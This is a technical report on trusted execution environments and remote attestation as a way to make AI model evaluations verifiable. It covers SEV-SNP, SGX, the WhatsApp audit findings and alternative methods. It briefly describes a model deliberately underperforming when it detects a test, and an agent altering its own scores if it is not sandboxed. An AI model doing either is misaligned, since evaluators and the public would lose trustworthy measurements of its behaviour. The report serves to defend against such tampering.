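# Trusted execution environments for AI measurement: Intel SGX, AMD SEV and NVIDIA H100 confidential computing

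## How a remote machine can prove what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or change. It can also prove to a remote party what it is running. Chip makers developed TEEs largely for cloud computing, where a customer's program runs on a computer that someone else owns and administers. The industry calls the use of TEEs confidential computing. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a program, called an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine (a software imitation of a complete computer), which is then called a confidential VM. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs large AI models, has its own confidential computing mode.

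TEEs also appeal to people who test AI models. A developer may not want to give its model to an outside evaluator, and outsiders have little reason to trust a test score that the developer reports. If the test runs inside a TEE, the hardware can sign a statement of which program ran. How far that statement can be trusted depends on a few parts that all three products share.

### Who can read a running program

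Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks. Data in use is harder to protect because a processor has to work on unencrypted instructions and numbers, which many parties can see while it works.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the layers of software that start before an ordinary application. A small program in the chip's read-only memory runs first, followed by the firmware that sets up memory and devices, a bootloader, and then the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. On rented machines, a hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. The application starts last and has the fewest privileges. The kernel controls which memory each program can access, so it can read every program's memory. The hypervisor has the same power over every virtual machine, including its kernel.

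*Protecting Data In Use From Firmware And Physical Attacks* (Weis, 2014) describes direct memory access, which lets disks, network cards and graphics cards read and write main memory without involving the processor. Without proper controls, such a device can reach any region of memory. Main memory also sits on chips separate from the processor, so a technician can probe the wires or remove the modules.

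Designers of TEEs assume that the host (the machine's operating system, hypervisor and firmware, and whoever runs them) is hostile. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, describe the aim of SGX as confidentiality and integrity on a computer where all the privileged software may be malicious. In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) trusts only its own processor, a small security processor on the same chip, and the protected virtual machine. It treats everything else (host firmware, hypervisor, drivers, plugged-in devices, other virtual machines) as malicious and possibly working together. Assuming a hostile host can make sense even for people who trust the cloud company. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, point out that a hypervisor has a large attack surface, and that there is value in not having to depend on it.

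The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, divides the TCB into the processor and its firmware, which the manufacturer supplies, and the program, which the user supplies. In practice, the user often doesn't supply all of the second part, because cloud providers put their own start-up firmware inside the confidential VMs they rent out.

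The industry's general definition of confidential computing and the vendors' promises differ on attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, such as a technician with a probe. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), written for a group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, counts anyone with physical access as unauthorised and includes eavesdropping on the memory wires in its scope. AMD's white paper covers analysis of memory chips away from the running machine, but excludes tampering with the memory wires while the virtual machine is running. When researchers reported a physical attack on memory, AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it would not provide a mitigation, because the attack was outside its published threat model. The vendor's narrower text matters more to someone relying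 on a remote machine, because the vendor decides what gets repaired.

### Access control inside the chip, encryption outside it

Data are unencrypted inside the processor, where access control protects them from the host. Whenever a program accesses memory, the processor translates the program's address into a physical one. A TEE adds a check on who owns the page, a block of memory typically four kilobytes long. AMD's version records ownership in a table with one entry per page, and software cannot write to the table directly. If the hypervisor tries to write to a page that belongs to a confidential VM, the processor blocks the write and raises an error.

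That check does not apply outside the processor, so encryption protects the data there. ANSSI describes three steps: the processor reads data from main memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the workload, the program works on the data in isolation, and the processor encrypts the results before they leave it. On AMD's chips, a hardware random number generator makes the key, and dedicated registers that no software can read store it. A hypervisor that reads a protected page gets only ciphertext.

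Gueron (2016), which presents the memory encryption engine Intel built for SGX, notes that an observer can still see when a write takes place and to which physical address. The encryption also does not cover data the program sends out. A confidential VM exchanges data with disks and networks through shared pages that it leaves unencrypted, and AMD tells customers to protect that traffic with ordinary tools such as HTTPS and full disk encryption.

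### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Suppose a TEE is running an evaluation (a test of an AI model's behaviour or abilities) and keeps in memory a running count of the dangerous requests the model has complied with.

Confidentiality means that the host cannot learn what the memory contains. Without it, the host could copy the secret test questions, or the model.

Integrity means that the host cannot change the contents unnoticed. Encryption alone does not provide this, as AMD's white paper explains. An attacker without the key cannot write a chosen number into the count, but can overwrite the ciphertext with junk, which the processor then decrypts into a random value. The effects are hard to predict because programs generally do not check whether their memory has been corrupted.

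Memory freshness guarantees that a read returns the latest value written, not an older one restored by an attacker. Without it, an attacker could copy the encrypted count when it is two, wait until it reaches forty, and restore the copy. The TEE wrote the old ciphertext with the right key and at the right address, so it decrypts correctly and the count is two again. AMD observes that such a replay works better when the attacker knows what the old data were. In a test that began a minute ago, the old data are not hard to guess.

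Many writers treat freshness as part of integrity. Gueron's definition of integrity requires a read to return the most recently written data, and AMD's principle is that a virtual machine "must always read the value it last wrote" or get an error. The distinction is useful because some designs provide one without the other.

A processor can detect altered data by storing a message authentication code beside each block. This code is a short tag computed from the data with a secret key, and altered data no longer match it. The tag does not reveal a replay, in which the attacker restores an old block along with its old tag. To detect replays, the processor needs some memory that the attacker cannot reach, such as a counter for each block that increases with every write and is used in the encryption. The chip cannot hold that many counters, so designers leave most of them in main memory and protect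 them with a tree of further counters, keeping only the root inside the processor. An old block then fails to match the tree. Checking and updating the tree adds memory traffic to many reads and writes.

The first version of SGX had such a tree. SEV-SNP instead relies on page ownership, so software that cannot write to a page cannot put an old copy there. This adds less overhead and protects against a hostile hypervisor, but not against someone who works on the memory wires directly, which bypasses the processor's ownership check.

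### The launch measurement

These protections apply once a program is running. But the host starts the program, and can change what gets loaded before then. Reshetova and Bilbao list the firmware, the kernel and the kernel's start-up options among the things a misbehaving host might alter. TEEs generally let the host load any software, but keep a record of what was loaded that the host cannot falsify.

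The record rests on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file changes the string beyond recognition, and for the functions in current use nobody has published a practical way to build a second file that matches the hash of a given one. The launch measurement is the hash, taken by the hardware, of what the host loaded into the TEE at the start. Since a program arrives in pieces, the hardware extends the value piece by piece:

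H_new = hash(H_old, hash(component))

The comma means that the two values stand end to end before hashing. The firmware consultancy 3mdeb (2020) describes the same operation for the security chips in ordinary PCs, and Broken by Design (2021) writes the chain out from an all-zero start. With three components it looks like this:

```
H0 = 000...0
H1 = hash(H0, hash(firmware))
H2 = hash(H1, hash(kernel))
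H3 = hash(H2, hash(application))
```

H3 is as short as any other hash, but it depends on every component and their order. If the host substitutes a modified kernel, H2 will be wrong. The host can still load anything it likes after that, but to produce the correct H3 it would need a component that turns the wrong H2 into the right H3. With a 256-bit hash, finding one by blind search takes about 2^256 attempts. The host also can't restore an earlier value, because the hardware only allows the value to be extended.

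*AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) gives AMD's variant, slightly simplified, as LD := Hash(LD || Page || Metadata), where LD is the launch digest and || means concatenation. The metadata include each page's type, so the same bytes loaded as a different type of page produce a different digest.

The hardware hashes only what is present at launch. To cover anything loaded later, each piece of software has to hash the next before starting it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the Internet Engineering Task Force's common framework for remote attestation. It gives the example of a computer whose read-only start-up code hashes the bootloader, which in turn hashes the kernel. The bootloader must not be able to change its own recorded hash. If one stage doesn't hash the next, everything after it goes unrecorded.

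Such gaps are common. ANSSI warns that the host can add memory pages to a running TEE and that these pages do not appear in the launch measurement. As of October 2025, it knew of no cloud offering for confidential VMs that let a customer audit the whole chain. Gloria Z considers incomplete coverage perhaps the most likely failure, and reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized it in an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. If a configuration flag or environment variable changes what the program does but is not included in the hash, an attacker can defeat the scheme without breaking the hash function. Two models that behave differently can also share a hash if the hashing scheme does not specify the order of a model's numbers.

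A launch measurement covers only what the machine loaded at launch. An attacker who later takes over the kernel can swap files without changing that measurement. One response is to repeat the check throughout the run, which is called continuous attestation. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft for public review, lists threats to continuous attestation and leaves the testing of its proposed defences to future work.

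### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is a protocol in which a TEE sends a distant party a signed report of its launch measurement and hardware state. The verifier is the party that checks the report. The steps below follow the Confidential Computing Consortium's generic outline, with details from Powell's account of AMD's version.

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable number, called a challenge or nonce, and sends it to the machine.
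2. The program inside the TEE generates a pair of keys, one private and one public. It passes the challenge and a hash of the public key to the hardware, and asks for a report.
3. The hardware assembles the report from the launch measurement, the identity of the chip, the firmware versions, the security settings and the data that the program passed in. It signs the whole with the attestation key, a secret key that the chip vendor has certified.
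4. The host carries the report to the verifier. It can delay or destroy the report, but any alteration spoils the signature.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it, looks for its own challenge, and compares the rest with values that it is prepared to accept.
6. Only now does the verifier send anything secret, encrypted so that the holder of the private key alone can read it.

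A valid signature shows only that somebody with a certain key signed the report, and anyone can make a key. The certificate chain ties the key to a real chip. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given owner. At AMD, a root key certifies an intermediate key, the intermediate key certifies the attestation key of one individual processor, and that key signs the report. The verifier needs only the root's public key in advance and can check each link from there. The Consortium adds that verifiers must be able to revoke a leaked attestation key, which means no longer accepting its signatures. Anyone who extracts such a key can sign a report with any launch measurement for a program that runs without protection. ANSSI notes that hardware attacks have extracted keys from chips before.

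The challenge prevents the host from reusing an old report. A timestamp would be less reliable for many TEEs because, as Birkholz and colleagues observe, their only clock is outside the TEE, where the host can set it. They also caution that a challenge shows only that the signature is recent, while the facts in the report may be older. If a machine started in March and signs a report in June, the launch measurement in that report is still from March.

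The public key in the report ties the verifier's connection to the TEE. Without it, the host could run the approved program in a genuine TEE and forward its valid report, but connect the verifier to an ordinary program whose memory the host can read. Every check would pass, and the host would get the verifier's secrets. ANSSI notes that such a report shows only that a TEE exists somewhere. When the hardware signs a report containing the key's hash, the verifier can encrypt secrets to that key. Only the TEE can then decrypt them, provided that the approved program generates the key pair inside the TEE and never discloses the private key. The verifier must check this by reading the program's code. AMD reserves 64 bytes of the report for the program's own data, which the firmware does not interpret. That is enough for two 256-bit hashes, one for the challenge and one for the key.

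The same key can also sign what the program produces. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for language models that score research proposals. The TEE signs each score before releasing it, so an auditor can connect the score to the attested program.

The verifier compares the launch measurement in the report with a known-good value, which the program's builder usually publishes. That value is a meaningless string unless outsiders can compile the source code and get the same bytes. Gloria Z reports that such fully reproducible builds are not yet the norm, and that many projects rely on a trusted build service, which adds another party the verifier must trust. The verifier should also check the firmware versions. After a vendor fixes a flaw, the version number in the report lets verifiers reject machines that lack the fix. The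 Consortium calls this TCB recovery, and it works only as long as the unchangeable part of the hardware is sound.

Most people who rely on an attestation report will never check it themselves, so Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the verifier, who checks the report, from the relying party, who acts on the verifier's conclusion. A member of the public who reads that a test result "passed attestation" is a relying party, and trusts the verifier's diligence as well as the chip.

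The procedure protects data because the program receives its secrets only at the end, after attestation succeeds. ANSSI explains that the program lies unencrypted on the host's disk before launch, where anyone could read a password stored in it, so it has to start without secrets and receive them later. A host can still run an altered version, but that version never receives the key, and the data stay encrypted. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that ships an encrypted machine learning model to its customers, whose devices obtain the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. ANSSI points out that if the cloud provider's own key service holds the keys, the customer is trusting the provider again, while a separate service adds a second system whose failure stops the work.

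### What lies outside every vendor's promise

No vendor guarantees that the program will run at all. AMD says that a malicious hypervisor can always refuse to run a virtual machine, and the Confidential Computing Consortium excludes denial of service from the threat model of current hardware. This matters when testing an AI model because a host operator who expects a bad score can cut the power and start again. The report from the later run contains no trace of the earlier one unless the test procedure is designed to count runs.

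A TEE does not protect a program from its own bugs, which remain the user's responsibility. ANSSI gives weak passwords and badly checked database queries as examples. A hostile host makes bugs more dangerous because it supplies most of the program's outside input. Reshetova and Bilbao mention a false time of day and tainted input to the random number generator, which kernel developers who assumed trustworthy hardware never had to guard against.

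Attestation also cannot show whether the input was true or the output sound. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of a weather report. A trusted computer can show that the data came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Bicakci similarly notes that attestation can establish which model and scoring rules an AI system used to process an input, but not whether the score was fair.

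Side channels are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing, power use or pattern of memory accesses. The Consortium gives the example of a common multiplication method in cryptography that performs one operation for each 0 in a secret number and two for each 1, so a record of the chip's power use reveals the number. Adding a dummy operation for each 0 prevents this. AMD's hardware does not specifically prevent side channels through structures such as caches, and the company leaves it to programmers to write sensitive code that avoids them.

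Attestation also depends on trusting the vendor. Gloria Z notes that anyone with access to the vendor's certifying keys could produce valid reports for arbitrary launch measurements without owning a chip. ANSSI lists manufacturers and their supply chains, including states able to coerce them, as outside the threat model.

Sources disagree about how much protection remains. The Consortium aims only to make attacks by a machine's owner economically or logically unattractive, and concedes that states and some academic laboratories may still find them worthwhile. ANSSI is more critical. It recommends confidential VMs as an additional layer of defence, but finds them not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks. It advises customers worried about such attacks to change provider or use dedicated, physically guarded hardware. ANSSI's assessment carries weight because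 it is a government agency that sells no chips, but it covers the products customers can rent, not the limits of what the technology could achieve.

It is also hard to confirm remotely that a machine is physically secure. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, observe that users of confidential VMs depend on reputable cloud companies to keep attackers away from the hardware, yet an attestation report does not show who operates the machine. A genuine chip on an attacker's workbench can produce a report that passes every check, just as one in a locked data centre can.

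## Why the process that tests an AI system must be isolated

Suppose a company announces that its model refused 98% of the dangerous requests in a test that no outsider watched. The argument for running such an evaluation in a TEE goes like this:

1. A score is evidence about a model only if that model, the stated test questions and the stated scoring code produced it.
2. Whoever controls the host can change any of the three.
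3. A checking program that runs under the host can report only what the host lets it see.
4. The checker must therefore run where the host cannot write, and the key that signs its findings must sit where the host cannot read.

A test score can be misleading even when the model and the questions are the right ones. For example, someone could raise the score by editing one line of the scoring code so that an empty answer counts as a refusal. Anyone who controls the host machine can make that edit in memory, even after an auditor has approved the file on disk. One employee with administrator rights could do this, or an intruder who has stolen those rights, even if the rest of the company is honest.

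A program relies on the kernel to read files from disk. Adding a second checker to watch the first does not help, because it relies on the same kernel. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders took over the server that compiled a company's network management software and added their own code to its updates. The source code never changed, so reading it did not reveal the tampering. Investigators found it only when they examined the build machines.

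Gloria Z describes one partial exception, a challenge that requires a GPU to compute something from a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) so quickly that it must already hold them in its own memory. But passing this challenge shows only that the weights are present, and a different model could still have answered the test questions.

The conclusion has two conditions because either can fail alone. If the host can write to the checker, it can make the checker report any hash. If the host can read the signing key, it can sign a score for a test that never took place, without using the checker. The signing key must therefore stay secret even when the model and the questions are public. As Hugenroth and colleagues point out, attacks on integrity are active, which limits the attacker's window of opportunity, but a stolen attestation key removes that limit.

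### Swapped weights

Suppose a developer sells one model, the product, and has trained a more cautious version of it, the stand-in. An evaluator wants a signed statement that the product, identified by the hash of its weights, earned a certain safety score. On an ordinary machine the procedure might run as follows:

1. The checker reads the weights file and computes its hash.
2. The inference engine, which is the program that runs the model, reads the weights file and loads it.
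3. The engine answers the test questions and the scoring code marks the answers.
4. The checker signs the hash together with the score.

The host gives the product's bytes to the checker and the stand-in's bytes to the engine. Both programs work as intended. The signature is valid and the hash is the product's, but the score is a correct measurement of the stand-in. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Running the two reads closer together does not remove it, because the host controls what each read returns.

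In a TEE, a single program can copy the weights into protected memory, hash that copy, and run the model from the same copy. The host cannot write to the copy, so it cannot change the weights after they are hashed. The host can still supply a stand-in model at the start, but the signed hash will then be that of the stand-in, and anyone who compares it with the product's hash will see that they differ.

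This works only if the program hashes the same data it uses. If it hashes the file on the host's disk and later reads the file again, the host can swap the file between the two reads, even though the TEE is genuine and the attestation report is valid. Gloria Z warns of a related mistake, taking the hash too early in loading. Many engines round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory, and a hash taken before the rounding does not identify the weights the engine uses. Large models also run on GPUs, so the weights must then move to a second device, which needs its own protection and attestation.

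### What the launch measurement has to cover

A model's behavior depends on more than its weights. A developer could also raise a safety score by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every question. Suppose the evaluation program reads the name of the prompt file from an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts). If the launch measurement does not cover that variable, the host can point it to a prompt that adds "refuse anything doubtful" without changing any hash. The same risk applies to the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, the limit on answer length, and any filter between the model and the scorer.

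The best public evidence on how such gaps arise comes from an audit of Private Processing, a service Meta built to offer AI summaries of WhatsApp messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta, its owner, cannot read them, and Private Processing runs language models on them in confidential VMs on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits examined the service in February 2025, before launch, with full access to the source code and the machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) treats Meta's own staff as possible attackers. An evaluator faces much the same situation, since the company under suspicion owns the machines, writes the software and asks outsiders to rely on an attestation report.

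The auditors made 28 findings and rated eight as high-severity. In one of the eight, the host supplied the confidential VM with a disk image of configuration files that the launch measurement did not cover. The VM used one of those files to set environment variables for a start-up service. A Meta engineer with access to the host could have used that file to run their own code inside the VM with full privileges, and attestation would still have succeeded. This would have compromised the integrity of the running program and the confidentiality of users' messages. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and restricts their values to short strings of harmless characters.

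Another high-severity finding concerned the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs that the kernel runs as it starts. The launch measurement did not include these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have supplied ones that read and wrote the VM's memory. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, and included that hash in the launch measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that a TEE must either measure each piece of data at start-up or treat it as potentially hostile.

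A third gap was that the VMs switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never requested an attestation report from the GPU. An insider could have installed a device that imitated a protected GPU, recorded the data and passed the work to an ordinary GPU. In an evaluation, such a device could also have returned another model's answers. Meta's VMs now check the GPU's report before the main service starts.

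The auditors rated one finding low severity for privacy, but it would have been serious in an evaluation. At start-up, the VM checked its model weights and prompts against hashes in a public log. When the auditors altered one of these files, the checking service printed an error and failed, but the main service started anyway. Users had no way to notice. An evaluation built this way would score the wrong weights even after the check had failed. The launch measurement could not have helped, because the code it measured already contained the mistake. Meta has since made the main service depend on the check.

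The hashing scheme for weights and prompts also had a flaw. It hashed the contents of each file in a folder, in the order of the file names, but left out the names themselves. In the auditors' example, files could be renamed so that the VM applied a prompt meant for short conversations to long ones, while the folder's hash stayed the same. The audit's executive summary lists this flaw as resolved, but its detailed fix review lists it as unresolved. The detailed review is probably right, since the audit's totals add up only if the flaw remained open. According to that review, Meta left the flaw because these files cannot contain code and internal access controls make the attack harder. Those reasons are reasonable for the privacy of messages, but much less so for a test score, which a renamed prompt could change without any code.

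Trail of Bits reports that Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly fixed four, and deliberately left eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity. The firm thinks the flaws are likely to recur in other deployments. It says many would have been caught by negative testing, in which engineers feed a system wrong inputs to see whether it refuses them. Meta's engineers missed these flaws even though attestation was central to their product, so evaluation software written by a small team will probably have some too.

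Software that loads after launch needs separate checks. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), in its October 2026 revision, describes a chain of these checks. The processor hashes the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. That file system checks the main one, which contains a program called the attestation agent. The agent checks the application, the models and the prompts, and adds the evidence to every report. This evidence therefore depends on the agent, which is itself checked through the chain that starts with the processor. When Hess and colleagues reviewed an early plan for this arrangement, they warned that an application that broke out of its container (the compartment that separates it from the rest of the VM) could produce reports with false hashes.

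That warning matters for AI evaluations because many of them let the model write programs and run them inside the TEE, next to the scoring code. A TEE protects the VM from the host, but it does not isolate programs within the VM from each other. Hugenroth and colleagues met the same problem with untrusted build scripts. They ran the scripts in a sandbox inside the TEE, and argue that neither the TEE nor the sandbox would have been enough alone. An evaluator who tests a capable agent also needs both, because otherwise the agent could change its own scores.

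### From the hash to the source code

Reviewers read source code, but the hardware hashes the compiled program, and in WhatsApp's case outsiders had no way to check that one came from the other. Hess and colleagues found that someone at Meta had compiled the bootloader by hand, and that the deployment process fetched it from internal storage. They concluded that a single engineer could have inserted malicious code that probably nobody, including Meta's own security engineers, would ever have discovered. Meta then set up automatic builds that record where each component came from. The images were still not fully reproducible, so the auditors counted this high-severity finding as only partly resolved.

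Reproducible builds would let outsiders recompile the source code and compare hashes. They are hard to achieve because timestamps, file order and even the build folder's name can affect the result. According to Hugenroth and colleagues, the Debian project, which maintains a large free operating system, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of Debian packages that could not be reproduced fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. The researchers add that reproducibility improves security only when independent builders keep checking.

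The paper's alternative, an attestable build, runs the compiler itself in a TEE. A publicly known machine image starts in the TEE, downloads the source code, and records the code's hash before the build begins. When the build finishes, the hardware signs a statement that links the machine image, the source hash and the finished program. In tests, this added 42 seconds at the start and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with a stricter sandbox. Attestable builds also work for closed-source code. An AI developer could let an auditor read its inference engine in confidence, then show everyone else that the engine used in the test was built from the code the auditor read.

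Anyone who relies on a reproducible build has to trust at least one of the people who rebuilt it, and that person's machine. An attestable build requires trust in the chip vendor instead. An attested evaluation already depends on the chip vendor, so a flaw in one vendor's chips could undermine both the build and the test. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running reproducible builds in TEEs from several vendors. If the results agree, the program can be trusted as long as at least one of the vendors can.

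Outsiders also need to know that everyone is looking at the same program. A dishonest operator could show reviewers a clean version and run another for one targeted customer. A transparency log, a public, append-only record of releases, makes this harder. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service announced in 2024 that runs the larger AI models behind features on Apple's phones and computers. Apple records the hashes of all the service's code in such a log. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the server's attested hashes against the log and encrypts the request only to servers that match. Apple also promises to publish every production image within 90 days of its log entry or when the relevant software updates come out, whichever is sooner, along with tools that let researchers run the software on a Mac.

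Apple can still release bad software, but not without leaving a permanent record in the log. Because publication is delayed, a bad release could be in use for weeks before outsiders can inspect it. Apple publishes only some of the security-critical source code, so researchers have to work largely from compiled programs. In the original design, Apple also made the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centres, so its customers had to trust one company for everything. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, describes the extension of the service to Google's data centres. Any component there that could leak user data depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*.

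A log also protects users only if their clients check it properly. WhatsApp's app did not check which log a proof came from, so a Meta engineer could have entered a malicious image in an unmonitored test log, and users' phones would have accepted it. Old entries never expired either, so an insider could have brought back a version with a known vulnerability. Meta fixed both problems. Hess and colleagues also noted that Cloudflare, which keeps the log, signs each batch of entries without linking it cryptographically to the one before. If Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could rewrite the log's history. In October 2026, Meta still described it as a simple log maintained by a third party.

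Meta makes the WhatsApp service's programs available to eligible researchers but keeps its AI models and system prompts private and logs only their hashes. Outsiders can tell from the log when the model changes, but not what the model does. An attested evaluation could provide that information by attaching a test result to the model's hash.

### Faults that isolation leaves in place

A TEE signs a test's result whether or not the test is good. The signature will be valid even if the questions were in the model's training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than ability.

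Developers can also choose which runs to publish. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so scores vary from run to run. Suppose a model reaches the pass mark in one run out of five. A developer who runs the test twenty times has about a 99% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8^20), and can publish a passing run with a valid report. An evaluator can require developers to register each run in a public log before it starts, so that missing results are visible. Developers can still run the test privately beforehand unless the evaluator keeps the questions secret until the registered run.

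Isolation also does not reveal a model that underperforms on purpose, for instance by getting questions about weapons wrong when it detects a test. In that case the right weights were tested and they did produce the reported score, so only a better test can expose the underperformance.

The deployed model may also differ from the tested one. A signed score applies to a product only if the product runs the same weights, prompts and filters. WhatsApp's app and Apple's devices already refuse to connect to servers whose software is not in the log, and customers could protect themselves by insisting on the same check for the hash of a tested model. Gloria Z points out that the host can still start a second confidential VM with a different model, and the first VM's report will not show it.

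### Zero-knowledge proofs and re-execution

Two other methods can tie a score to a model, and neither needs special hardware. The first is a zero-knowledge proof, a short mathematical certificate that a computation was done correctly, which anyone can check without seeing the secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to evaluations. The developer commits to a fixed set of private weights, runs the model on public test data, and publishes a proof that those weights achieved the stated score. Swapping in different weights for the test fails because the resulting proof does not match the commitment to the product's weights. The developer can do all of this on its own machine. Readers have to trust the mathematics, the software that implements it and, for some proof systems, that someone destroyed the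 secret values from a one-time setup, but they don't have to trust the host or a chip vendor.

The obstacle is the amount of computing required. In June 2026 Gloria Z still put the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. If the slowdown were a factor of a thousand, a one-hour evaluation would take about six weeks of computing, and at ten thousand it would take more than a year. Using more machines would shorten the wait without lowering the total cost. The developer also has to see the test questions to make the proof, so this method alone does not suit an evaluator who wants to keep them secret.

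Re-execution, in which a second party runs the test again and compares the results, is simpler. It takes at most about as much computation as the original run, and often much less, because the second party can repeat a random sample. If the developer first commits to all its answers and has falsified one in twenty, an auditor who then repeats 60 of them, chosen at random, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer (1 − 0.95^60). The comparison must allow for small differences, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding.

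However, the developer has to give its weights to the second party, which many developers will not want to do. Readers have to believe that the second party is competent and independent of the developer. The second party must also hash the weights it receives, or the developer could supply the stand-in both times.

| Method | Added cost | Whom the reader must trust | Who can see the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
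| TEE | Modest: about 14% for compiling software, in tests by Hugenroth and colleagues | The chip vendor, those with physical access to the machine, and the reviewers of the code | The developer and the program in the TEE |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Several orders of magnitude, according to Gloria Z | The proof system and its software | The developer |
| Re-execution | One more run, or a fraction of one for a sample | The second party | The developer and the second party |

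Zero-knowledge proofs currently take too much computation for large models. If the developer will give its weights to somebody the public also trusts, such as a government institute, re-execution is easier than using a TEE, and nobody can forge its result by exploiting a flaw in a chip. TEEs become worthwhile when no such party exists. Gloria Z suggests combining the two methods by having an auditor repeat randomly chosen workloads inside a confidential VM, which would keep the model private. If the second run used a different vendor's chips, a flaw in one vendor's design would not be enough to falsify both results.

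## Intel SGX and its successor TDX

Intel introduced SGX in 2015. Intel's later design, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects a whole virtual machine instead of an enclave. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that TDX still relies on SGX's mechanism for remote attestation. Anyone who accepts a TDX report therefore depends on both designs.

### Protected pages inside an ordinary program

An enclave sits inside an ordinary program, much as a software library does, and the developer puts in it only what needs protection. Costan and Devadas give the example of a cloud service that processes medical images. The code that decrypts and processes the images and encrypts the results goes into the enclave, while the code that receives and stores the encrypted files stays outside. Earlier designs attested all the software on a computer or in a virtual machine. SGX attests only the enclave's contents,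 so verifiers have much less code to read.

The computer sets aside a region of main memory for enclaves, and the processor blocks the kernel, the hypervisor and plugged-in devices from accessing it. Enclave code can read the memory of the surrounding program, which makes it easy to pass data in. If the program tries to read the enclave's memory, the processor returns a value with every bit set to 1, and it ignores attempts to write.

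The operating system still assigns pages of this region to enclaves, because it already manages memory for every other program and Intel wanted existing systems to need few changes. Since the operating system may be hostile, the processor keeps its own table with an entry for every protected page. Each entry records which enclave owns the page, the address the enclave uses for it, and whether the enclave may read, write or execute it.

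Suppose an evaluation enclave keeps the code that records a pass on one page and the code that records a fail on another. A hostile operating system could swap the two pages in its address tables to make every fail count as a pass. The processor raises an error because the address in use doesn't match the one in its own table. It also refuses to assign one page to two enclaves.

Outside code can enter an enclave only through special instructions and at points that the enclave's author has fixed. Otherwise the host could jump past a security check. Exits are harder to control because hardware events constantly interrupt programs and the operating system has to handle them. Before handing over control, the processor saves the enclave's register values inside the enclave and replaces them with dummy values.

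When protected memory runs short, the operating system can move pages to ordinary memory. The processor encrypts the pages before they leave and checks that they are unaltered and current when they return. *Secure Content-Based Routing Using Intel Software Guard Extensions* (2017) notes that the software that moves the pages therefore does not have to be trusted.

The operating system can still see which pages an enclave uses and when, and this may reveal something about the data. Intel did not promise to prevent this. *SGAxe*, a paper on SGX's failures in practice, quotes the company's view that preventing side-channel attacks "is a matter for the enclave developer". Because of such limits, Costan and Devadas concluded that a security-conscious developer could not in good conscience rely on the original SGX for secure remote computation.

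### From a local report to a quote

An SGX report contains two identities. MRENCLAVE is the launch measurement, and MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key of whoever signed the enclave, usually its author. According to tutorial slides hosted by INCOSE IL, every enclave comes with a signed certificate, which the processor checks before the enclave starts.

A verifier who checks only MRSIGNER doesn't have to update anything when the author releases a new version, but will accept any program the author signs. If an AI developer signs the enclave that tests its own model, MRSIGNER gives an outside evaluator almost no information about how the scoring works, so the evaluator needs to check MRENCLAVE.

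SGX produces a remotely checkable report in three steps:

1. The enclave asks the processor for a local report. It contains both identities, version numbers, and a short piece of data that the enclave chooses, such as the hash of a test result.
2. The processor adds a message authentication code, made with a key that never leaves the machine. Another enclave on the same machine can check this code, but a distant verifier cannot.
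3. The quoting enclave, which Intel wrote and signed, checks the code and signs the contents with the attestation key. The result is called a quote.

The report also shows whether the enclave runs in debug mode, which lets the host read and change most of the enclave's memory. A verifier has to reject a report from an enclave in debug mode even if both identities are correct.

At first, verifiers depended on Intel to check quotes. Under a scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID, each processor had a signing key that belonged to a group, and Intel's attestation service confirmed that some member of a valid group had signed the quote. Anyone who used the service in production needed a commercial licence. Intel closed the service on April 2, 2025.

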